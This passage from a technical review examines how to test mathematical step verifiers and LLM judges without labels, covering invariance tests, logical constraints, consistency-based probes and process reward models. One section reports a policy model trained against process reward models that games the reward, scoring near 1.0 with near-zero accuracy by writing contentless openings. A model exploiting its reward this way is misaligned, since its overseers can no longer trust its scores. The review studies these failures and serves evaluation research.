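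3. If one category contains another, a classifier that outputs "not an animal" for a cat is making an error.
4. Classifiers are usually right.

The unknown values can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and each broken rule carries a penalty. For the rule about cities and animals, let a be the classifier's score for "city", b the estimated truth of "animal", and e the classifier's estimated error rate. The penalty is a + b − 1 − e, or 0 if that is negative. With a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and e = 0.2, it is 0.5. The program can lower it by raising e, which treats the classifier as less reliable, or by lowering b, which treats the phrase as less likely to be an animal. It searches for the values that minimise the weighted sum of the penalties for all phrases and classifiers together.

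The method often needs the rule that classifiers are usually right, which is an assumption. If every estimated truth is reversed and every error rate e becomes 1 − e, the classifiers' outputs fit the rules about matching the truth equally well. Because of the same ambiguity, a verifier with 24 flips in 200 pairs could be wrong anywhere from 6% to 94% of the time.

Logical constraints can sometimes remove the ambiguity. A verifier that is always wrong passes a negation test, because it rejects the true claim and accepts the false one, but it fails some tests that compare a lemma with one of its instances. R is false, but its instance for 24 is true, since 4, 6 and 24 all divide 24. An always-wrong verifier would accept R and reject that instance, which is a contradiction because R implies the instance. Mutually exclusive categories can also expose the error. If one of seven categories applies,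 an always-wrong verifier would reject that one and accept the other six, which can't all apply.

Platanios and colleagues tested the method on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers. One data set had seven mutually exclusive categories, and the other had 11 categories with both kinds of constraint. The gap between the estimated and true error rates was 0.152 on the first data set and 0.180 on the second. These figures appear to be sums over the six classifiers, so the average gap per classifier would be about 2.5 and 3 percentage points. The best competing methods had gaps of 0.229 and 0.291.

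It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from the logic. The new method's gaps were 34% and 38% smaller than its best competitor's on the data with constraints, but they were also 5% to 25% smaller in four comparisons without any. These comparisons also differed in their categories and classifiers, so they only suggest that the constraints helped. The inferred answers for individual phrases were much less reliable than the error rates, scoring 0.51 and 0.62 on the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect classifier scores 1.

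This method would need to be adapted for step verifiers. The same seven categories apply to every noun phrase, so a classifier's error rate for "city" is an average over many thousands of cases. Claims in a proof don't come in fixed categories, so a tester would have to find a way to group them. The method also needs several classifiers that make different mistakes, because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

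### Judges that cannot rank six answers

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 general language models as judges without using any labels. The test was not built for step verifiers and is not evidence about them, because the judges compared whole answers to 650 questions, only some of them mathematical.

Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. The local measure is the share of pairs for which the two judgements disagree. The global measure is the smallest number of the 30 judgements that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one judgement has to change. Correct judgements would fit a ranking, so this number is a lower bound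 on errors.

In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers, so they were similar in quality. The last column below follows from the local measure, because each pair with conflicting judgements needs at least one change.

| Judge | Pairs with conflicting judgements | Changes needed for a ranking, out of 30 | Changes needed just to settle those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
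| GPT-5-Chat | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |

The paper's summary states that both Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in "nearly a quarter of difficult cases", which is accurate for Gemini but not for GPT-5-Chat.

Checking the full ranking added little. Across all 13 judges, order swaps alone account for at least 89% of the necessary changes. The ranking check added more on the mathematical questions, up to 21% of the changes for Gemini-2.5-Pro. These figures may understate the circular preferences, because a pair with conflicting judgements can be settled in whichever direction fits a consistent ranking. Still, for these judges, an invariance test alone would have found most of the provable errors.

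On 599 questions with known preferences, judges that contradicted themselves more often also made more errors. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the global label-free measure and 0.89 for the local one. This is good evidence that the measures can rank a mixed group of models by accuracy, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini-2.5-Pro, but it doesn't show that a particular consistent judgement is right.

Part of the inconsistency seems to come from shifting standards. When a judge wrote down its criteria once per question and used them for every pair, the local measure fell by 16.1% and the global one by 11.0%. Random variation also contributes an unknown amount, since the local measure doesn't separate it from the effect of order. Human annotators did not do much better, disagreeing on 33.2% of the hard pairs, but Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so this figure includes ordinary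 differences of opinion.

A process reward model would pass the ranking test automatically, because numerical scores always form a ranking. It is more useful to check whether a judge's scores agree with its own direct comparisons. On the hard questions, the two agreed only 32.5% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 41.5% for GPT-5-Chat. If the scores were coarse, ties could explain some of the disagreement.

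### Tests derived from first-order logic

*LGMT* takes its tests from first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some". A general language model reads premises and a conclusion and is asked to answer "true" if the conclusion follows, "false" if its negation follows, and "unknown" otherwise. The tests were not built for step verifiers, and they use everyday problems rather than mathematical proofs.

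All 20 of the paper's relations are equivalences, so they test invariance but don't cover chaining or passing from a lemma to an instance. The introduction uses contraposition as an example, but contraposition isn't one of the 20.

Six models changed their answers on between 20.8% and 29.4% of 3,091 pairs. Changes to the conclusion had the largest effect, altering 33.8% of answers on average. One of these adds a plainly false alternative, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one", and it changed the answer 37.5% of the time. Double negation changed the answer 33.4% of the time, and adding an irrelevant premise only 14.8%. Replacing the names of properties and objects with abstract symbols changed 33.1% of answers, which looks like strong evidence that the models rely on familiar words.

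The example given for renaming, however, is a false alarm. One of the original premises is that a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", and the conclusion is that supervised learning is used to train it. The model under test answered "true". After the renaming, that premise reads, in effect, "if anything is used to train the model, it is a machine learning algorithm". None of the renamed premises states that anything is used to train the summarisation model, so the conclusion no longer follows. The model under test answered "unknown" and gave this reason, but *LGMT* counts the answer as a failure.

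The meaning changed when someone translated the original English into logic, before any renaming. The audit would not catch this, because it compared each rewritten text with its formula, and the two can match even when the formula doesn't match the original text. GPT-5.4 made this comparison for 360 reported failures, and people then read the 54 it had flagged. They found five false alarms, about 1.4% of the 360. The true rate is probably higher, especially for renaming, which replaces the wording of the whole problem.

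The later *LGMT* tool lets users add their own relations and uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check them on five sample formulas. This check guards against faulty logic, but not against a faulty translation into logic.

### What exists for mathematical claims

There seems to be no published study that gives a step verifier logically linked claims and counts the contradictions among its verdicts. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) tested whether models chain inferences, but it used everyday sentences such as "Henry found John".

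The nearest test is in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), where general language models judged whether one mathematical sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, so swapping the sentences should not change a verdict of contradiction. The swap changed that verdict in 49 cases, about one in ten. The paper gives the total as 495 but describes it as 5 times 93, which is 465. The rate is about the same with either total.

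Another experiment in the same paper would be easy to adapt to proofs. It replaced the first sentence in 279 pairs with an unrelated true one, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four models then correctly answered "neither" in essentially every case, so they were not judging only whether the second sentence was true. In proof B, a tester could replace the facts about 4 and 6 with an irrelevant theorem and keep the conclusion about 24. A verifier that still accepted the step would be judging only the conclusion.

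## Which wrong verifiers pass these tests?

Invariance tests check only whether a verdict depends on how a step is written. Suppose a tester groups together all the versions of each step. The versions in a group share a label, so a verifier passes if it gives them all the same verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. With two possible verdicts per group, there are 2ᴺ ways to assign verdicts to N groups, and only one matches all the labels.

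Proofs A and B have six steps between them. With ten versions of each step, a verifier gives 60 verdicts, which can come out in 2⁶⁰ ways, or about a billion billion. All but 64 of these patterns contain a flip and fail the test. Of the 64 that pass, one is right about every step, one is wrong about every step, and 20 are right about exactly three. The test can't distinguish them because its outcome depends only on the verdicts, not on the labels. Adding more versions of each step doesn't help, since 64 patterns still pass.

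All 64 patterns pass, so any reason to trust a stable verdict has to come from outside the test. Training makes some patterns far more likely than others, so a verifier that passes doesn't necessarily have a 1 in 64 chance of being right. Only measurement on problems with known labels can show how often stable verdicts are wrong.

Logical links between claims rule out some of the remaining patterns. For example, four claims about an unknown integer n might be that it is divisible by 24, by 12, by 4 and by 2. Each claim implies the next, so a verifier that accepts one must accept all the later ones. This leaves five of the 16 possible patterns, and which of the five is right depends on n. The links can narrow the patterns to one only if they in effect prove or refute every claim.

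### Verifiers that are wrong in every wording

Negating a claim exposes a verifier that accepts everything. A verifier that rejects everything is harder to catch if it judges whether a claim follows from the premises, because sometimes neither the claim nor its negation does. It also satisfies all the other rules. To catch it, the tester needs a step that logic alone guarantees, such as "n is even, so n is even".

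A verifier that inverts every correct verdict passes the negation test, but a conjunction can expose it, as can a lemma and its instance. For example, the claim that one of any three consecutive integers is always divisible by 3 is true, and the claim that one of them is always divisible by 5 is false, so their conjunction is false. The inverted verifier accepts the conjunction but rejects the first claim, because it accepts a conjunction whenever it accepts at least one of the parts.

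A more realistic verifier gets most steps right but applies a false lemma throughout, such as R, the rule behind proof B. R fails for a number as small as 12, but the first counterexample to a false rule can be very large. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for every n above 1, at least half of the integers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257. A verifier that used the conjecture as a lemma would pass every instance test that used only smaller numbers.

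A verifier might also judge how fluent a step is instead of whether it is correct. Rephrasing exposes this only if the rewrite reads noticeably better or worse than the original, and language models usually write fluent rewrites. Chen and Besenk's filter, which discards rewrites to which a language model assigns low probability, would remove many of the rewrites that could expose such a verifier. Negating a claim works better, because the two versions usually read about equally well, so the verifier accepts both.

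A verifier that ignores the question accepts a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. Rewriting the proof can't reveal this, but changing the question can if a step uses a fact stated there. In one example from *Reward Under Attack*, a man works 3 miles from home, and one step in the solution is that he walks 3 miles to work. If the tester changes the distance in the question to 8 miles, that step can't be correct for both questions, so a verifier that accepts it both times is wrong at least once.

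### A false theory without contradictions

Checks on linked claims can catch all of these verifiers because their verdicts eventually conflict. But a verifier can also be wrong without ever contradicting itself.

In Euclidean geometry, if a point is not on a line, exactly one line through the point is parallel to that line. Hyperbolic geometry assumes that there is more than one. As a result, the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180°, and two triangles with the same angles always have the same size. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians built models of the hyperbolic plane inside Euclidean geometry, so a contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would imply one in Euclidean geometry.

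Suppose a verifier judges the claims in a Euclidean proof by whether they are true in the hyperbolic plane. It rejects "three angles of this quadrilateral are right angles, so the fourth is too", because the fourth angle is always less than 90° there. Every claim is either true or false in the hyperbolic plane, so the verifier accepts exactly one of each claim and its negation. It also never accepts a lemma and rejects an instance, and it handles conjunctions and chains of implications correctly. These rules come from logic, which is the same in both geometries, so checking more linked claims will never produce a contradiction.

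The tester can still catch this verifier by writing the Euclidean parallel axiom into the premises. If the verifier still adds its own hyperbolic axiom, its premises contradict each other and imply both that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° and that they add up to less. Accepting both conclusions is a mistake, because the premises as written are consistent. However, the tester has to guess which assumption the verifier gets wrong.

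A real verifier is unlikely to assume hyperbolic geometry, but it could easily get a convention wrong. Some authors count 0 as a natural number and others start at 1. The step "Since n is a natural number, we can divide by n" is valid only if the natural numbers start at 1. A verifier that assumes the wrong convention for a paper misjudges every such step in it, whatever the wording, so its verdicts stay consistent.

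### Looking for truth by consistency

Researchers studying the internals of language models have run into the same problem. Their experiments directly test whether consistency is enough to identify truth, though they don't involve step verifiers.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to answer yes-no questions without labels by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation. For each question q they made two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to give each text a probability p of being true. Training minimised the average over all questions of

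(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

The method, called contrast-consistent search, averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, adding questions with wrong answers to the prompt cut the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

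The condition doesn't show which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy. They also described a method that needs no labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so their conjunction is also false, and the group containing the conjunction is the false one. The same check exposes an inverted verifier, but it works only if the model handles conjunctions correctly.

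Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can satisfy the condition without tracking truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. If p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q), the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is 0, its lowest possible value. The probe then answers "yes" exactly when h(q) = 1. For N questions there are 2ᴺ such rules, the same as the number of verifiers that pass an invariance test.

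A second theorem extends this to probes that give probabilities between 0 and 1. The proof picks an arbitrary rule and replaces p with 1 − p for both texts wherever the probe's answer differs from it. The answers then follow the rule, and the loss stays the same. This requires a symmetrical version of the loss, because the original favours low probabilities. For example, the original loss is 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, but 0.02 for 0.1 and 0.8.

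The theorems prove that such probes exist but not that training will find them. A simple probe may be unable to compute a given rule from the activations, and its outputs never quite reach 0 or 1. What a probe learns depends partly on which features are most prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

In one experiment, the probes had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but each text also contained a randomly chosen word, either "Banana" or "Shed". The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many identified the random word perfectly. In a second experiment, the text gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of classifying the review. In a third, Alice had given wrong answers about companies in earlier examples. Nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent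 search then predicted the wrong answers she would have given about new companies.

These probes may not represent what Alice thinks. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe in the second experiment could just be detecting whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the text. Either way, the probe was consistent under negation but did not track the review.

The consistency condition may not have been responsible for the original success. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that takes the direction in which the activations for "yes" and "no" differ most across questions, and it was right 70.1% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and the consistency method gave similar answers. Truth was probably prominent in the activations for those questions, so either method could find it.

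Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency conditions to have the same weakness, because a language model has to represent what different people believe to predict text well, and those beliefs are also largely consistent. This is a conjecture, but the hyperbolic verifier shows that it holds in principle, even for a method that checks every rule of logic.

### Later attempts to find truth without labels

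One response was to remove distracting features before training the probe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so a prominent feature such as "Banana" has less influence.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for labels that don't contradict one another, and adds the condition that a language model can predict them from one another. On solutions to school maths problems and questions about common misconceptions, the method performed as well as training on correct labels. This doesn't show that consistency was enough, because the only logical rule in these tasks was that two different answers can't both be true, and it served mainly to rule out trivial solutions such as labelling everything the same.

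The method failed when the intended concept wasn't one the model would naturally use. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than guessing. In the same paper, human annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including contrast-consistent search, on pairs of solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when extra punctuation was added, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. When the task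 was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues also tried variants of these methods, including separate normalisation of clusters, but none solved the problem reliably. They warn that without labels, such failures can go unnoticed.

Probes built to detect lies can also rely on the wrong feature. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions as characters such as a Ptolemaic astronomer, who denies that the Earth goes round the Sun. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the resulting falsehoods. All eight also failed at least one of three tests that paired the truth with a misleading cue. In one, the model had to write its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer did so. A new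 probe passed all three, so these particular failures are avoidable.

### Two process reward models that pass rewording tests

*Reward Under Attack* ran its rewording test on two step verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, and also tested them with changes that should lower a solution's score. A solution's score was the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step's score for Skywork. The table shows the average change in that score.

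| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Making the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

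Rewording mostly changed scores by less than 0.1, but this may slightly overstate the models' stability, because reviewers re-read only the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5 and could discard them. Both models still pass by any reasonable tolerance.

The results for a swapped question are less clear, because the paper's text and averages conflict on which model is better at noticing a wrong question. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises the mismatch, with changes clustered around −0.8, while most of Qwen's scores hardly move. But the average fall is larger for Qwen, and Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of them can be −0.8 or lower. Neither model seems reliable, although small average falls could partly reflect solutions whose scores were already too low to drop much further.

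Both models also missed deliberate corruptions. One corruption added the phrase "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a solution, though nothing in the problem supported it. Such additions barely lowered Skywork's scores on average. Many of Qwen's scores fell by 1, but many others hardly changed. If every change were −1 or 0, the average change of −0.78 would mean that Qwen missed 22% of the corruptions.

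The paper concludes that these models mainly detect fluency, which fits Skywork better than Qwen. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average, so Qwen must often compare the solution with the question.

### Training a language model to please the verifier

Another experiment trained a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, using process reward models as the only source of reward. The model learned to write whatever scored well. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but it combines figures from two separate runs.

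In the run with a smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The low accuracy isn't surprising, since a small model would struggle with these problems, but Skywork's score is meant to estimate the chance of success, so 0.8 is badly wrong for solutions that almost always fail.

In the run with Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to stop after writing only that it would solve the problem step by step. This is a failure of the training setup but arguably not a false accept, because Qwen's score reflects whether any step is wrong, and a sentence with no mathematics contains no mathematical error.

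A follow-up test showed that the effect of rewording on scores depends on the source of the solutions. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the language model's solutions averaged 0.246 before it was trained with Skywork and 0.641 afterward. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. In the earlier test, which used a larger Skywork model, rewording hardly changed the scores of ordinary solutions. The trained model had apparently learned wordings that raise the score, and a test on ordinary solutions would rarely include them.

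The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, and the paper attributes it to content. But accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero, so much of this gain probably came from wrong arguments that score well however they are worded.

### Can a verifier do without the question?

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) removed the question and tested whether reward models could still pick good solutions. A language model wrote several candidate solutions to each question, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of maths problems. Swapping means replacing the question with one from a different problem. The first three models are process reward models, while the last scores whole solutions, so it is not a step verifier.

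| Reward model | Candidates | No selection | With question | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama process model | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama outcome model | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Without the question, the models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally coherent and make little use of the problem. The Skywork figures are weak evidence for this, because selection added only two or three points and a difference of 0.2 or 0.4 could easily be chance. The Llama models gained much more from selection and also lost more without the question.

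A serious objection is that many steps can be checked without the question. A reader can tell that 8x = 12 doesn't give x = 3 without knowing where the equation came from. Solutions also often repeat the important facts from the question, as proof A does when it mentions three factors. So a perfect verifier would also keep much of its accuracy without the question.

The last column of the table also shows that these models don't ignore the question. A model that did would choose equally well with the right question, the wrong one or none. All four models chose worse with the wrong question than with none, and with the wrong question both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection.

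The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a verifier can detect proofs of the wrong theorem. All the candidates were attempts at the same problem, so a verifier could rank them well by checking for internal mistakes. On an open problem, an author may give a sound proof of an easier statement, and a verifier that checks only for coherence would accept it.

### What each test can expose

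The table assumes that every rewrite is faithful and that verdicts don't vary at random. For splitting, it also assumes that someone reads any finer step that the verifier rejects. Each "yes" or "no" shows whether a suitable test can expose the error.

| The verifier… | Rephrasing | Renaming | Reordering | Splitting | Linked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacts to particular phrases | Yes | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
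| reacts to variable names | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| reacts to a step's position | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| misses errors inside long steps | No | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| accepts every step | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| rejects every step | No | No | No | No | Yes if verdicts mean "true"; otherwise only with a step that logic guarantees |
| inverts every correct verdict | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes, with conjunctions or instances |
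| applies a false lemma throughout | No | No | No | If a finer step states the lemma and the verifier rejects it | If the verifier rejects a consequence of the lemma |
| judges by fluency | If the rewrite reads better or worse | Rarely | If the new order reads worse | If the finer steps read worse | Usually, with a claim and its negation |
| ignores the question | No | No | No | No | Only if the tester changes the question |
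| applies a coherent false theory | No | No | No | No | Only if the premises state the axiom it gets wrong |

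## How often are stable verdicts wrong in practice?

An invariance test misses every error that a verifier repeats on all versions of a step, so the value of a stable verdict depends on how common such errors are. A user deciding whether to trust a stable verdict needs the error rate among stable verdicts, while a tester measuring how many errors the test misses needs the share of all errors that are stable.

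Suppose a verifier gives 1,000 verdicts, of which 150 are wrong. When a tester rewrites the steps, 120 of the verdicts change, and 50 of those were wrong. The numbers are invented:

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 stable verdicts | 780 | 100 | 11% |
| 120 unstable verdicts | 70 | 50 | 42% |

An unstable verdict is nearly four times as likely to be wrong as a stable one, so the test gives a useful warning. But two thirds of the wrong verdicts (100 of 150) are stable, and discarding every unstable verdict only lowers the error rate from 15% to 11%. By comparison, a test unrelated to correctness would leave about 88% of the errors among the stable verdicts, because 88% of all verdicts are stable.

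Nobody seems to have published either number for a step verifier. The available measurements cover models that answer questions and judges that grade whole proofs or rate general text. They also use "consistency" in three senses: giving the same verdict when run again on the same text, giving the same verdict on a rewritten text, and writing a rationale that supports the verdict. A model can be consistent in one sense but not another. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 mini answered a multiple-choice science question 50 times, about 80% of the runs agreed on average. But in a sample of 48 questions, its most common answer stayed the same across two reorderings of the options only 35% of the time.

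### Finance questions under rewriting

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured both numbers over rewrites. Despite the title, the models they tested answered finance questions rather than judging other work. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam, an exam for market technicians, and FinQA, which asks for free-form calculations from financial tables.

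Other language models wrote and checked up to ten kinds of rewrite, with three variants of each. Some rewrites paraphrased, translated or negated the question, swapped its symmetric conditions, or added irrelevant text or true background. Others reordered or relabelled the answer options, reworded the wrong ones, or varied the instructions for reasoning. An answer counted as stable if agreement across the original and its three variants was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

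Of the 23,170 answers, 89.7% were stable. Of the stable answers, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the unstable ones. Keeping only the stable answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of all errors would have remained.

Zhang and colleagues argue that stable errors are a deep property of the models, but two of their supporting results are weaker than they look. In the first, raising the agreement threshold from 0.5 to 1 only reduces stable errors from 7.2% to 5.05% of all answers. But with four answers, the agreement score can only be 1, 0.59, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, so any threshold above 0.59 requires all four to match, and raising it further changes almost nothing.

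The other is that 77.7% of stable errors had identical wrong answers throughout, which is called complete answer collapse in the paper. This appears to reflect the question format. The 942 stable errors with identical answers exactly match the number of stable errors on the three multiple-choice sets, and the remaining 271 match the number on FinQA. A multiple-choice answer can't pass the 0.8 threshold without being identical throughout, so the 77.7% is probably just the share of stable errors that came from multiple-choice questions.

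Stable errors occurred with every kind of rewrite, usually in 3.5% to 9.7% of answers. GPT-5.5's highest rate was 9.65%, with irrelevant text, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 9.48%, with added background. The irrelevant-text result may come from the questions, since none of its 67 stable errors had identical answers, which suggests that all were on FinQA. Claude's lowest rate was 0.24%, on negated questions, but negation changes the correct answer, so it doesn't test invariance.

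The four sets had similar error rates but differed in how many of the errors were stable:

| Question set | Answers that were wrong | Answers that were stable and wrong | Share of errors that were stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA level 1 | about 7.9% | 3.8% | 48% |
| CFA level 2 | about 8.9% | 5.2% | 58% |
| Market technician exam | about 9.1% | 5.4% | 60% |
| FinQA | about 9.0% | 7.5% | 83% |

Level 2 of the CFA exam requires longer calculations than level 1, so this is some evidence that errors on harder questions are more often stable. FinQA is harder to compare because it has no options to reorder or relabel. All these figures are less certain than they would be if the 23,170 answers each came from a different question. They come from only 800 questions, and one that a model reliably gets wrong can contribute dozens of stable errors.

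### Running the same model again

Zhang and colleagues build on *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), which studied repeated runs. In that paper, Tan, Sun and colleagues took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at a higher temperature. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. On science and trivia questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The share of errors that are stable therefore grew as the models improved.

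They also tested a common error detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. The chance that it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one was 82% to 92% for inconsistent errors, but only 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors, where guessing would give 50%. This follows almost from the definition, because when all the samples agree, the detector finds no variation and can't rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one.

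The best evidence on judges of whole proofs comes from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had four open models and two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accept or reject AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems. Human experts had already graded these proofs. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. They measured consistency as the share of proofs that got the same verdict in all three runs with the same prompt.

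The models differed much more in consistency than in accuracy. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting, but the small models were up to 25 points less consistent. More reasoning made every model more consistent. The small models' extra errors were mostly false accepts. Their false-accept rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the frontier models' rate, while the average false-reject rates differed by only 1.1 points.

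Naik and colleagues don't report how often unanimous verdicts were wrong, but their figures are enough to estimate a range. On one of the three sets of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 75.5% and gave the same verdict all three times on 76.8% of proofs. If balanced accuracy is close to ordinary accuracy, about 24.5% of all its verdicts were wrong. On the 23.2% of proofs where its verdicts were split, one or two of the three must have been wrong, which accounts for between 7.7 and 15.5 of those 24.5 percentage points. The remaining 9.0 to 16.8 points come from unanimous verdicts, so between 12% and 22% of those would be wrong.

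Naik and colleagues then combined 12 calls to the model, using eight prompts, and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. This raised Qwen's balanced accuracy to 85.2% and its consistency to 92.0%. By the same calculation, between 10% and 13% of the unanimous verdicts were still wrong. The share of errors that were unanimous went from between 37% and 68% to between 64% and 82%. It is likely that the better verifier made fewer errors overall and that a larger share of them were stable, as with the larger models in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

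The more repeatable of two judges can be the less accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each score 300 answers to general questions three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. But Llama's scores were 27.7 points from the human average, compared with 18.6 for Qwen.

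Llama's scores also correlated less with the human scores (0.275 against 0.340), though this difference is well within the margin of error. Much of Llama's inaccuracy came from leniency. It scored answers 23 points too high on average, and rerunning a judge can't reveal a constant bias. Two judges are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a tester who picked the more repeatable judge could end up with the less accurate one.

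### Rationales that support the wrong verdict

A judge's verdict is suspect if it contradicts the judge's own written rationale. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a verdict that agrees with its rationale can be trusted. Twelve general language models compared pairs of answers to everyday requests in seven languages and explained their choices. An entailment model then inferred which answer each rationale favoured.

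When a judge disagreed with the human annotator, 65.8% of its rationales still supported its verdict, as measured by an entailment model. The true figure is probably higher. In a sample of these rationales, the model recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 70%, while people who read them without seeing the request or the answers recovered it from 87%. Those readers recovered the human annotator's verdict from only 2%.

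"Wrong" here means different from one annotator's preference, so this isn't evidence about mathematical errors. But proof judges can make the same kind of mistake. Naik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B sometimes approved a proof by repeating its flawed argument, and sometimes invented a missing justification instead of reporting the gap. A judge that accepted the last step of proof B could likewise explain that 4 and 6 both divide the product, so 24 does too. This explanation would be consistent with the verdict because both contain the same error.

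### Choosing a judge and trusting a verdict

Stability is fairly good evidence of which judges are more accurate. Mikhailov and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers in each pair. The share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 31.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Across the 12 judges, the rank correlation between this share and agreement with human preferences is about 0.85, or 0.70 without the three models that often failed to give a valid verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues found a similar relation among judges of whole answers. In the experiments of Thomas and Thomas, more accurate models tended to flip less.

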